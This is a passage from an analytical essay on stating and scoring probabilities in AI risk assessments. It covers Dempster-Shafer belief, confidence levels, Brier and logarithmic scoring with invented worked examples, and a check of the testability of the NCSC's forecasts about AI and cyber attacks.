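| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

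Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* derives a general form of Dempster's rule from such assumptions. AI experts mostly share their evidence, so the rules can count the same evidence twice. Lohn recommends a form of pooling for such cases that gives a result between the experts' own figures.

### The case for one number

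The main argument for a single probability is that decisions imply one. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £1 billion. On average it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%, so a government that buys it is acting as though the chance is at least that high. A Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% don't settle the decision, because the government would reject this safeguard if it used the Belief and buy almost any safeguard if it used the Plausibility.

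Lohn suggests that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that lead to stronger policies. Relying on these numbers could be dangerous, because plausibility is highest where nobody has looked for evidence against a risk. A government that did so would spend the most on the threats it had studied least, including some that don't exist.

But buying the safeguard shows only that the government puts the chance above 1%. If reasonable estimates range from 3% to 30%, they all support the purchase, and the government doesn't need to choose between them. If the safeguard costs £100 million, the threshold is 10%, and the government does have to choose. It could adopt a rule such as "plan for the worst figure in the range", but this amounts to using 30%.

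Some people object that no probability makes sense for an event that can happen only once. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the reply that every event is unique in some way, depending on which other events count as similar. No two elections have the same candidates and voters, yet people forecast elections and score the forecasts, so uniqueness alone isn't a barrier. But forecasters can learn from hundreds of fairly similar elections, and they have no comparable record for human extinction.

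An analyst can also give a single probability and still admit ignorance by stating a confidence level with it. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes an example. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that a nuclear reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But his analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts, so he could give the judgement only "with low confidence". Bush's policy was to strike first only against an imminent threat, and he decided that such weak evidence couldn't justify an attack. The near-certain likelihood would have misled him on its own, but Hayden could still report it as long as he added that his confidence was low.

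Lohn's practical advice is much closer to this than his criticism of probability suggests. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that the event won't. A compiler can put the answers in the reasons column.

### What rounding costs

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouraging. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the story to introduce a test of whether precise numbers contain real information or only appear to.

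Their data come from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The forecasters answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. They calculated a Brier score for the original percentages, then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a band and calculated the score again. With three bands, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. If rounding had removed only false precision, the scores would have stayed the same or improved.

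The table shows how much worse the average score became.

| Forecasters | US Directive 203's seven words | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Most forecasters would lose little accuracy by using seven words instead of percentages. They would lose much more with three bands, which the researchers compare to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. The best forecasters lost the most in percentage terms, partly because their original errors were so small. Their median loss with seven equal bands was 10.2%, a quarter of their mean loss. Forecasters with more training and practice tended to benefit more from precision, while education and numeracy made little difference once the researchers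 controlled for forecasting skill.

The experiment probably understates the loss from using words, because it assumes that everyone reads a word as the exact middle of its band, which real readers are far from doing.

It is less clear that the result applies to long-range AI risks. The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for shorter and longer periods within the tournament, but they say their data can't describe forecasts over several years. The NCSC's forecast about automated attacks covers more than two and a half years, or about 13 times the tournament's average. A forecast to 2100 covers about 350 times the average. Tournament forecasters could also learn from their results, which nobody forecasting to 2100 can do.

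The results of rounding small probabilities are mixed, and many of the worst AI risks have small probabilities. When superforecasters gave an event less than about a 14% chance, rounding made their scores 86% worse on average. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with very rare events. But across all forecasters, rounding these low estimates improved the median score by 0.5%, which suggests that many people's very low estimates were too extreme. An ordinary expert's "0.1%" for an AI catastrophe may contain no more information than "below 5%".

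None of this justifies leaving the number out of a table. Readers who distrust the difference between 12% and 15% can round both to "highly unlikely", but they couldn't recover the numbers if the table gave only the words.

### Confidence as expected revision

Analysts can also express a confidence level as a number. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much the estimate might change with new information. Analysts usually combine these into one rating, although one part can justify high confidence while another justifies low confidence, and different parts can matter for different decisions.

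The search for Osama bin Laden shows why it helps to separate them. In autumn 2010, US intelligence officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Pakistan. Obama asked them to find out more. By the following spring they had run out of ways to do so. The evidence was still circumstantial and the officials still disagreed, with estimates of the chance that he was there ranging from 60% to 95%. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's account, the only major change was that waiting was no longer likely to produce better information, and this was decisive in Obama's choice to order the raid.

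Laplace's rule can show how much an estimate may change after more tests. The untested AI design starts at 50%, and after three tests its estimate will be 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, all equally probable beforehand. A table could print that range beside the 50%. The well-tested coin's 50% would hardly need a range, because three more tosses would barely change it.

For an AI risk, an analyst might write "10% now, probably between 3% and 30% after a year's evidence". The analyst should also give a number for "probably", such as an 80% chance that the later estimate will be in that range. They should also state what evidence they expect, because an estimate will move further if a government pays for a large trial than if everyone waits for news.

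If an analyst gives a range for next year's estimate, the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, should average to today's estimate. Suppose today's estimate is 10% and the year's only evidence will be one safety test, after which the estimate will fall to 3% if the model passes or rise to 30% if it fails. These figures are consistent only if the chance of failure is about 26%. If the analyst thinks the model has a 50% chance of failing, today's estimate should be 16.5%.

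Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether decision-makers use this kind of information. They gave 223 national security officials short scenarios, such as a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. They also varied how reliable the evidence was, how much the analysts disagreed, and whether more investigation could change the analysts' assessment. When the analysts largely agreed, the officials' average support for gathering more information was 5.19 out of 7 if the assessment could change and 4.31 if it couldn't. When the analysts disagreed, the gap was much smaller: 5.32 if the assessment could change and 5.01 if it couldn't.

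In another experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated all three parts of confidence for each one. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns across questions. People can evidently tell the parts apart, but the experiment didn't test whether the forecasts they expected to change actually changed.

An estimate can also be stable when little evidence supports it. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any probability would be largely speculation, but further study is unlikely to change it much in time to be useful. An accurate entry for such a claim would be "10% now, between 9% and 11% next year", which a reader might mistake for solid knowledge. The table should therefore keep the rating of the evidence and add the expected range beside it.

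### What a later reader could check

These entries differ in how much they let a reader check, and when.

| Entry | What a later reader could check |
|---|---|
| "10%" | Over many such claims, whether about one in ten came true |
| "Between 3% and 30%" | Over many such claims, whether the share that came true was in the range |
| "Belief 0.1%, Plausibility 99.7%" | Whether the evidence for and against was as weak as the analyst said; outcomes would show almost nothing |
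| "10% now, 80% chance of 3–30% after a year's evidence" | The same as for "10%", and after a year whether the new estimate is in the range |

A very wide probability range is as hard to prove wrong as a claim that something "could" or "may" happen. Readers can penalise a range for its width as well as its error, but they then have to decide how much weight to give each. They don't have to decide this for a single probability, because the Brier score already rewards forecasters for being both accurate and definite.

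Analysts can keep a later estimate inside the expected range by refusing to change their minds, so a separate panel should make that estimate, using the evidence that the entry named. Over many rows, about 80% of the new estimates should fall inside their ranges. If only half do, the analysts were too sure of their figures. Readers can learn this long before anyone knows whether the catastrophes will happen.

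## How is a table scored once the outcomes are known?

The scorer compares each likelihood in the table with what happened and summarizes the results in a few numbers. The ten claims below are invented to keep the arithmetic short. They use three likelihood words from the British yardstick, and the scorer replaces each word with the midpoint of its range.

| Word | Midpoint | Claims | Came true | Sum of squared errors |
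|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 4 | 4 | 0.0025 |
| Likely | 65% | 3 | 2 | 0.6675 |
| Unlikely | 30% | 3 | 1 | 0.6700 |
| All | | 10 | 7 | 1.3400 |

### The Brier score

An outcome counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. For each claim, the scorer subtracts the stated probability from the outcome and squares the result. A "likely" claim scores (1 − 0.65)², or 0.1225, if it came true and 0.65², or 0.4225, if it didn't. The Brier score is the average of these squares, which is 0.134 for this table. A perfect forecaster would score 0, someone who wrote 50% every time would score 0.25, and someone who was certain and wrong every time would score 1.

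The score is named after the American meteorologist Brier, who complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that earlier scoring systems encouraged weather forecasters to hedge, because working out which forecast would score well was often easier than analysing the weather. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are double those used here. Published Brier scores may use either scale, so it helps to check which before comparing them.

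Analysts get the best (lowest) expected score by writing the probability they believe, and hedging makes it worse. If an analyst believes a claim has probability *p* and writes *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. An analyst who believes 30% can expect 0.21 for writing 30%, and 0.25 for writing either 10% or 50%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "strictly proper" if stating one's real belief is the only way to get the best expected score.

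Some simpler rules fail this test. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as an example of an improper rule. Under that rule, the analyst who believes the probability is 30% can expect an error of 0.42 for writing 30% and only 0.30 for writing 0%. Analysts who wanted a good score would round every forecast to 0% or 100%.

### The logarithmic score and the confident miss

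The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, depends only on the probability the analyst gave to what happened. For a claim at 30%, that probability is 0.30 if the claim came true and 0.70 if it didn't. The scorer takes its natural logarithm and drops the minus sign, so lower is again better.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the claims are independent, the score corresponds to the probability assigned to the exact set of outcomes that occurred. For the ten-claim table, that probability was 2.0%. Assigning 70% to every claim, the share that came true, would have given 0.22%. The outcomes were therefore about nine times as probable under the table's figures as under a uniform 70%.

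The two scores can conflict when a confident claim fails. Suppose one of the four "almost certain" claims turns out false, which makes the base rate 60%.

| | Brier, author | Brier, base rate for every claim | Logarithmic, author | Logarithmic, base rate for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven claims true | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.393 | 0.611 |
| One "almost certain" claim fails | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.759 | 0.673 |

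After one miss, the author's Brier score is still slightly better than the base rate's, but the author's logarithmic score is clearly worse. It is also worse than the 0.693 that someone would get by writing 50% throughout.

The Brier penalty for the failed claim is 0.95, and the maximum is 1. The logarithmic penalty is 3.7, and it would be 6.9 if the author had written 99.9%. If the author had written 100%, the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, and the average would stay infinite no matter how many later claims succeeded.

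*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. If a catastrophe happens, forecasters who gave it 4% and 0.04% get Brier scores of 0.92 and 0.999, but logarithmic scores of 3.2 and 7.8.

The logarithmic score also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Someone who believes 30% expects to lose the same amount under the Brier score whether they write 10% or 50%, but under the logarithmic score they expect to lose almost twice as much by writing 10%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that, in general, when two forecasts have equal and opposite errors, the more uncertain one gets the better logarithmic score.

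*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) warns that real players may overreact after a few very large penalties. The prospect of such penalties doesn't always deter players, either. The mathematics department at York runs prediction tournaments for football championships, and MacKay (2025) reports in *Who has the best probabilities?* that after the department switched to logarithmic scores, some players put 100% on one result near the end and finished with an infinitely bad score. For a table written in yardstick words, the Brier score is the safer main measure. A scorer can print the logarithmic score beside it if the analysts also gave numbers and nobody wrote 0% or 100%.

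### What the Brier score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome variance

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, shows that the parts are differences between three Brier scores. The first, 0.1340, is the table's actual score. The second, 0.1333, is the score the table would have received if each word had stood for the share of its claims that came true, which was 100% for "almost certain", 67% for "likely" and 33% for "unlikely". The third, 0.2100, is the score for giving every claim the base rate of 70%.

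Calibration error is the first score minus the second, or 0.0007. It is small because the author's 97.5%, 65% and 30% were all close to the shares that came true. Discrimination is the third score minus the second, or 0.0767, and it measures how far the three words separated claims that came true at different rates. Outcome variance is the third score, 0.21, and depends only on the mix of true and false outcomes, which the author couldn't control. Together they give back the first score, since 0.0007 − 0.0767 + 0.21 is 0.134.

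If one of the four "almost certain" claims fails, the calibration error rises to 0.0207, discrimination falls to 0.0317, the variance rises to 0.24, and the score becomes 0.229. The calibration error is about thirty times larger than before, mostly because 75% of those claims came true when the stated probability was 97.5%.

Readers can correct for calibration error. If they learn from a long record that an analyst's "almost certain" claims come true 75% of the time, they can read the phrase as 75% from then on. Zhu and Ebert point out that no such correction can improve discrimination. If an analyst's "likely" and "unlikely" claims come true equally often, reinterpreting the words won't help readers tell which claims are more probable.

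Calibration error and discrimination need to be read together, because Murphy's formula measures discrimination without regard to direction. If every "unlikely" claim came true and every "almost certain" one failed, discrimination would be high, and only the calibration error would show that the analyst's ratings were reversed.

Small tables also make the decomposition unreliable, and dividing ten claims among three probability words already leaves few claims in each group. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the decomposition overestimates how much recalibration could improve an analyst's score, because some of the pattern in any sample is luck. In the extreme case, each claim has its own probability, so every group contains one claim that came true either 0% or 100% of the time. The formula then gives the highest possible discrimination and attributes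 the whole score to calibration error, regardless of who wrote the table.

### Scoring words

The score of 0.134 uses the midpoint of each word's range, which the author never stated. If each word stands for the same probability throughout, other values in the ranges give scores between 0.133 and 0.141. If the probability can vary from claim to claim, the score could be anywhere from 0.098, with every true claim at the top of its range and every false one at the bottom, to 0.179, with the reverse. The scorer should print both limits beside the midpoint score. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to the choice of value because the range for "almost certain" extends almost to 100%, so the penalty for one failed claim at that level could be anything from 3.0 upwards.

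Scoring by midpoints can also give analysts a reason to hedge again. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, apply the honesty requirement to forecasts such as "chance of rain: 10–20%", where a good rule should lead people to choose the range that contains their real belief. Under midpoint scoring, analysts do best by choosing the word whose midpoint is nearest to their belief. This is nearly always the correct word on the British yardstick, but often isn't on the American scale. For example, the American "unlikely" covers 20–45%, with a midpoint of 32.5%, so an analyst who believes 43% would expect a better score for "roughly even chance", whose midpoint is 50%.

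*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* proves that no single-number score can be strictly proper when analysts give their own lower and upper probabilities. A scorer can still check these ranges over many claims, but shouldn't use them to rank analysts.

The IPCC's terms cover overlapping ranges, which makes their midpoints debatable. "Likely" covers 66–100%, with a midpoint of 83%. But an author who thought a claim had a 95% chance of being true could have written "very likely", so in practice "likely" may mean 66–90%, with a midpoint of 78%. If 90% of an author's "likely" claims come true, the author was too cautious by 7 points measured from the wider range's midpoint, or by 12 points measured from the narrower one's. If any rate within the range counts as correct, the author made no error. The overlap also means that two authors who both give a claim a 95% chance can put it in different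 groups when Murphy's grouping is used. A table that uses this scale should require authors to choose the narrowest term that fits.

Many published forecasts use words that have no official probability range. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) asked experienced readers to write down the probability that each document implied, regardless of their own beliefs, and averaged the answers. Other people, who saw neither the documents nor the readers' figures, then researched whether each event had happened. The study covered 237 events in 14 political forecasts from two commercial publishers and the US intelligence community.

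The researchers kept the original wording, even when it was vague. One forecast was that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied probability at 70%, 30% and 50%, and the two raters disagreed about whether the event had happened. Such cases were a minority. The readers' figures correlated reasonably well, although one reader's average was 71% and another's was 62%. The raters reached a usable verdict on 187 events.

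Most readers interpreted the forecasts after the events, so knowing the outcomes could have biased them. Lehner and colleagues compared these results with those for three documents that readers had interpreted near the start of the forecast period. The early readings had about the same calibration and better discrimination, so there was no sign that hindsight had made the forecasts look more accurate. This is a weak check because the two sets covered different years. An organisation that wants to score AI risk reports in 2028 would do well to collect readers' figures now.

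Scores also depend on what authors choose to publish. Authors tend to write about events they think will happen, and 61% of the resolved forecasts had inferred probabilities between 70% and 90%. Discrimination will look poor because most of the forecasts are similar. Lehner and colleagues think calibration is the more informative measure for such documents. The other measures become meaningful again if several reports have to answer the same well-defined questions.

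### Testing the confidence level column

None of these scores uses the confidence level. Suppose an analyst assigns a 30% probability to twenty claims with high confidence and to twenty others with low confidence. If both groups are well calibrated, about six claims in each will come true and both will have a Brier score near 0.21. So we shouldn't expect low-confidence claims to have a higher Brier score than high-confidence claims with the same probabilities.

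The confidence rating indicates how far off the 30% may be, so high-confidence entries should show less calibration error than low-confidence ones at the same likelihood. Thin evidence tends to mislead analysts about a whole subject at once. If they misjudge how well models write malware, their likelihoods for malware claims will all be too high or all be too low. The scorer should therefore calculate the gap between the stated likelihood and the share of true claims for each subject, then average the squared gaps. Otherwise, overestimates on one subject would cancel out underestimates on another. Chance alone typically moves the share of true claims by about 10 percentage points in a group of twenty, so this test needs many claims.

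Comparing the estimates with later revisions is a quicker test, because the scorer doesn't have to wait for outcomes. In this invented example, a separate panel re-estimates ten claims after a year.

| Original entry | Estimates a year later | Average revision | Average squared revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, high confidence | 28%, 33%, 30%, 27%, 34% | 2.4 points | 0.0008 |
| 30%, low confidence | 12%, 55%, 30%, 41%, 8% | 15.2 points | 0.031 |

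Here the confidence ratings predicted how stable the estimates would be. If both groups had moved by 10 points, the ratings would have been no guide to stability. The scorer has to compare entries with the same likelihood, because an estimate of 97% has little room to rise. The entries also have to cover the same period and a similar amount of new research, or the difference between the groups will mostly reflect which topics received more funding.

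Large revisions might also mean that the panel was guessing. The last column helps check this once the claims are settled. If the new estimates reflect real evidence, their Brier score should be lower than that of the old ones by about the average squared revision, which is 0.031 for the low-confidence group. If they do no better than the original 30%, the panel changed its estimates without learning anything. The test covers only stability, which is one part of what the rating means.

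### How many claims are enough

Even a perfectly calibrated author would have at least one failure among the four "almost certain" claims about 10% of the time, so it takes many more claims to tell overconfidence from bad luck.

Suppose a judge says 90% but is right only 75% of the time. The scorer decides in advance to call the judge overconfident if so few claims turn out true that a calibrated judge would have at most a 5% chance of doing that badly.

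| Claims given 90% | Result that counts as overconfident | Chance of catching this judge | Chance of wrongly accusing a calibrated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 or fewer true | 22% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 15 or fewer true | 59% | 4.3% |
| 40 | 32 or fewer true | 82% | 4.2% |

With ten claims, the overconfident judge passes almost four times out of five, so a pass on a short table is very weak evidence of good calibration. That figure assumes all ten claims have the same likelihood. If they are spread over three likelihood words, each word has only three or four claims, and a pass is even weaker evidence.

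Comparing two forecasters takes even longer when they are similarly accurate. MacKay imagines one who knows the true probabilities, all near 50%, and another who is always 10 points off. The second will have the better Brier score 16% of the time after 100 questions, and 2% of the time after 400. Being 10 points off adds an average of 0.01 per question to the Brier score, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by 0.1.

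MacKay also gives a rule for real forecasts, where nobody knows the true probabilities. A gap between two forecasters' average scores could easily be luck if it is less than twice the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their forecasts, divided by the square root of the number of questions. In the ten-claim table, the author and the base rate typically differ by 0.28. Dividing by the square root of ten gives 0.089, so the threshold is about 0.18. The author's lead was only 0.076, so even the good version of the table doesn't show that the author had any skill. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concluded from the same rule that he had probably been lucky.

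All these figures depend on the claims being independent. Claims about AI often aren't, because many depend on the same pace of progress. In the worst case, twenty claims at 90% either all come true or all fail. The overconfident judge is then caught 25% of the time, however many claims the table has, and a calibrated judge is wrongly accused 10% of the time.

Even a weak correlation between claims can greatly reduce the information they provide about how often the judge is right. If every pair of claims has a correlation of *r*, then *n* claims provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty claims are equivalent to about 4.2 independent claims and forty to about 4.5, and no number of claims would be equivalent to more than 5.

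Nobody knows how correlated AI claims are, but a compiler can reduce the correlation by spreading claims over subjects and deadlines that don't all depend on the same models. It also helps to add a few rows about the pace of progress, such as the length of task that models can complete. If those rows fail, a run of other failures probably had one cause, and the scorer can count the run as roughly one mistake.

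### Rules that keep the score fair

The compiler should fix the full list of claims, the resolution criteria and the scoring rule before any outcome is known. Otherwise, the compiler can easily improve the score by adding safe claims. If the compiler adds ten trivial claims at 97.5% to the ten-claim table and all of them come true, the Brier score halves to 0.067. But the lead over the base rate falls from 0.076 to 0.060, because the base rate is now 85% and almost anyone could have scored well.

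Claims with the same deadline should be scored together after it passes. A claim that something will happen by the end of 2028 can be confirmed as soon as the event occurs, but it can't be shown false until the deadline. A scorer who counts only the settled claims in 2027 will therefore find mostly true ones and may wrongly conclude that the author was too cautious.

Someone other than the author should judge the outcomes, preferably without seeing the likelihoods. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, argue from research in other complex fields that experts who review their own work often draw lessons that measurement contradicts. Outside judges also make mistakes. In the 2012 study, when two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed only 79% of the time. If 75% of a set of claims came true and the judges are right 90% of the time,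 the recorded share will be about 70%, and a forecaster who correctly gave each claim a 75% likelihood will look slightly overconfident. Using two or three judges and publishing how often they agreed lets readers allow for these errors.

Ambiguous claims should stay in the results. Suppose the judges can't decide whether one of the "almost certain" claims came true. Dropping it gives a score of 0.149, which hides how much the score depends on that claim. The report should instead say that one claim is undecided and that the score is 0.134 if it is true and 0.229 if it is false. Dropping disputed claims may also skew the score, since authors argue hardest about the claims they seem to have got wrong.

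Rewards can encourage people to misstate their confidence even when the scoring rule is good. MacKay explains that a prize for the winner alone gives people near the top a reason to exaggerate. When he was leading with a few matches left, he made his forecasts more cautious than his calculations to protect his position. A bonus for every table that scores below 0.15 would have a similar effect. Any reward should instead rise by a fixed amount for each 0.01 drop in the Brier score, and everyone should submit their forecasts before the first result comes in.

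Every score needs a simple forecast on the same claims for comparison. The 70% base rate in the example is a demanding comparison in one way, because nobody knew it beforehand. Brier gives a case where it rained on three days out of ten, although the usual rate was two in ten. Forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.21 on the scale used here, and forecasting 20% would have scored 0.22, so a forecaster deserves some credit for seeing that the period would be wetter than usual.

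A past average can also be too easy to beat when there is a trend. Siegert tested forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period of warming, using a score that measures error in degrees. The forecasts scored 0.14, against 0.22 for the long-run average and 0.18 for a simple forecast based on the previous summer. Comparing them with the simple forecast instead of the average removed almost half of their apparent advantage. Measures of AI can change much faster than summer temperatures, so a forecast that the recent trend will continue is usually a fairer comparison than the past average.

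Readers can supply another comparison by writing down their own probabilities before they open the report. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* found that reading intelligence-style reports did not, on average, make readers' forecasts more accurate.

Some scorers express the comparison as a percentage. The author's 0.134 is 36% lower than the base rate's 0.21, which meteorologists would call a skill score of 0.36. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from hedging becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. With only ten claims, it is better to print both scores and let readers subtract one from the other. Readers should compare only scores for the same set of claims, because an author with easier questions can get a lower Brier score with less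 skill.

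## Can the judgements in published AI risk reports be checked?

The ten invented claims all had clear outcomes, so scoring them took only arithmetic. Judgements in published AI risk reports are seldom so easy to settle. The NCSC's two assessments of AI and cyber attacks are a good first test because its analysts use the British yardstick, which already puts them ahead of most writers on the subject. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, looked two years ahead. The May 2025 assessment, which contains the claim about fully automated attacks, looks ahead to 2027.

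### Forecasts, statements about the present, and advice

The 2024 assessment opens with eight key judgements and the 2025 assessment with six. By a rough count, ten of the fourteen contain a forecast, three describe the present and one gives advice.

Statements about the present can be too vague to test. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that all types of attacker were already using AI "to varying degrees". That phrase sets no minimum level of use, so it would cover a criminal who had once asked a chatbot to translate an email.

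Advice can look like a forecast if it contains a probability word. In 2025 the NCSC wrote that organisations using AI systems will "almost certainly need to maintain up-to-date cyber security measures" on them. This is sensible, but no event could show that they hadn't needed to. Scoring it as a forecast would therefore credit the agency with a correct prediction made with 97.5% confidence.

Five of the ten judgements with a forecast have a closing date. Some of the others have no date, so the reader has to take one from the title or introduction, and some run to a certain year "and beyond", so they have no end date. None of the ten includes a measure, a starting level or a source that could settle it. Six forecasts from the two assessments, including some from the main text, show how much a scorer would have to fill in.

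| Forecast | Date | Measure | Baseline | Source to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks | January 2026 | None | None | None |
| 2024: more advanced uses of AI are "unlikely" before 2025 | End of 2024 | None | Implied: no such uses yet | None |
| 2024: easier access for novices will "likely" contribute to ransomware | January 2026 | None | None | None |
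| 2025: fully automated, advanced attacks are "unlikely" | End of 2026 or end of 2027 | Partly, in the wording | Implied: no such attacks yet | None |
| 2025: AI will "almost certainly" cut the time between disclosure and exploitation of a flaw | 2027 | Time | "Days" | None named, but data exist |
| 2025: there is a "remote chance" of universal access to AI for cyber defence | 2027 | Partly: access for everyone | None | None |

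The forecast about universal access is the safest of the six. Hardly any technology reaches everyone within two years, so an analyst could have made this forecast without knowing anything about AI.

### Did AI increase the number of attacks?

The NCSC's forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks reached its deadline in January 2026, but there is still no clear verdict on it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025, which covers nearly the whole period. It cites figures showing that attacks on people's logins and identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year. Both fit the forecast, but they count different things, and the NCSC never said which count it meant. "Impact" is even vaguer,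 since it could mean money lost, records stolen or days of disruption.

Showing that AI was responsible is harder. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI is contributing to the speed and scale of attacks, but that its exact effect on their frequency is unknown.

The 2024 assessment ends with something like a test, stating that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of operations "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". This treats the predicted result as proof of its cause. Suppose a country recorded 1,000 attacks in 2023, and attacks had been growing by 10% a year before criminals used AI. At that rate, it would record 1,210 attacks in 2025 without any help from AI. If it recorded 1,300, only the 90 attacks above the trend would be evidence of an AI effect, but under the agency's test all 300 attacks above the 2023 level would be attributed to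 AI. A fair scorer would mark "attacks rose" as probably true and "because of AI" as undecided.

The ransomware forecast has a different fault, which is that "contribute" has no minimum. A single ransom attack that began with an AI-written email would make the forecast true. Bengio and colleagues report that underground markets already sell AI-generated ransomware, which easily meets that standard. Yet the analysts called the outcome only "likely", or 55–75%. They presumably meant a contribution large enough to matter, but didn't say how large.

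### Uplift without a measure

The 2024 assessment has a table of how much AI would help attackers over the two years. It covers three groups of attackers, from highly capable states to novices, and five activities, such as phishing and writing malware. The grades in the key, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift". Few readers would guess without the key that "uplift" means more than "moderate uplift". One of the fifteen cells reads "no uplift", which isn't in the key.

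The assessment does not define any of its grades. Suppose AI raises a novice's success rate at phishing from 1% to 3%, and a state's from 40% to 50%. The novice has the larger relative gain, since its rate triples while the state's rises by a quarter. The state has the larger absolute gain, at ten percentage points compared with two. Either could be the one with "significant uplift", depending on which measure is used.

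The cell for states writing malware and exploits reads "realistic possibility of uplift", which mixes a likelihood with a size. On the British yardstick, "realistic possibility" means a chance of 40% to just under 50%, but the reader can't tell whether that is the chance of any uplift or of the third grade of uplift. The other fourteen cells give a size but no likelihood, so nobody can compare them with this one.

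The text and the table also disagree. According to the text, the middle group of less capable states and commercial companies would gain "moderate" uplift in phishing, reconnaissance and data theft over eighteen months. The table covers two years and gives that group "moderate uplift" for reconnaissance but the higher grade, "uplift", for phishing and data theft. The extra six months might explain the difference, or one of them might be a mistake. Because the grades aren't defined in measurable units, even the analysts would struggle to say which was right.

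A trial like the invented one with 60 novices could supply the unit by comparing how many people finish a task with and without an AI model. For example, an agency could define "moderate" as a 20–50% rise in the number who finish. Later trials could then show whether its grades were correct.

### "Advanced uses" and the missing breakthrough

The forecast that more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025" has the clearest deadline of the six. The assessment doesn't define "more advanced", but it mentions one use that might qualify, AI that generates malware that can evade security filters. Bengio and colleagues describe malware that contacts an AI service while it runs and gets new code for evading antivirus software. They still call it experimental, and it stops working once the AI provider suspends the attacker's account. Judging by the public record, then, the forecast was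 probably right about 2024. A state that succeeded in secret would not appear in that record, and the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that some states had enough malware to train such a model.

The 2024 analysts also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period. They were right to state this assumption, and they asked for it to be kept under review. But their glossary defines transformative AI as an advanced system "with transformative impact on society", which doesn't help anyone decide whether a breakthrough has occurred. If advanced uses had appeared in 2024, someone could have defended the forecast by saying that the model behind them was the breakthrough. That excuse wouldn't work for the forecast of more attacks, because a breakthrough would have made that forecast more likely to come true.

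In 2025 the analysts dropped this assumption and warned that "technical surprise is likely". The change affects what their probability words mean. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance without a breakthrough and a 90% chance with one, and a breakthrough has a 20% chance. An analyst who assumes no breakthrough would call the attack "unlikely", while one who allows for a breakthrough would put the chance at 42%, a "realistic possibility". Readers who compare the two assessments word by word could therefore mistake a change of assumption for a change of opinion, or miss a real change of opinion.

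### How fast attackers exploit a known flaw

When a software maker announces a flaw, attackers try to exploit it before customers install the fix. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation "has shrunk to days" and that AI would "almost certainly reduce this further". This is the most testable of the six forecasts because it has a quantity, a rough starting level and, from the surrounding text, a deadline of 2027.

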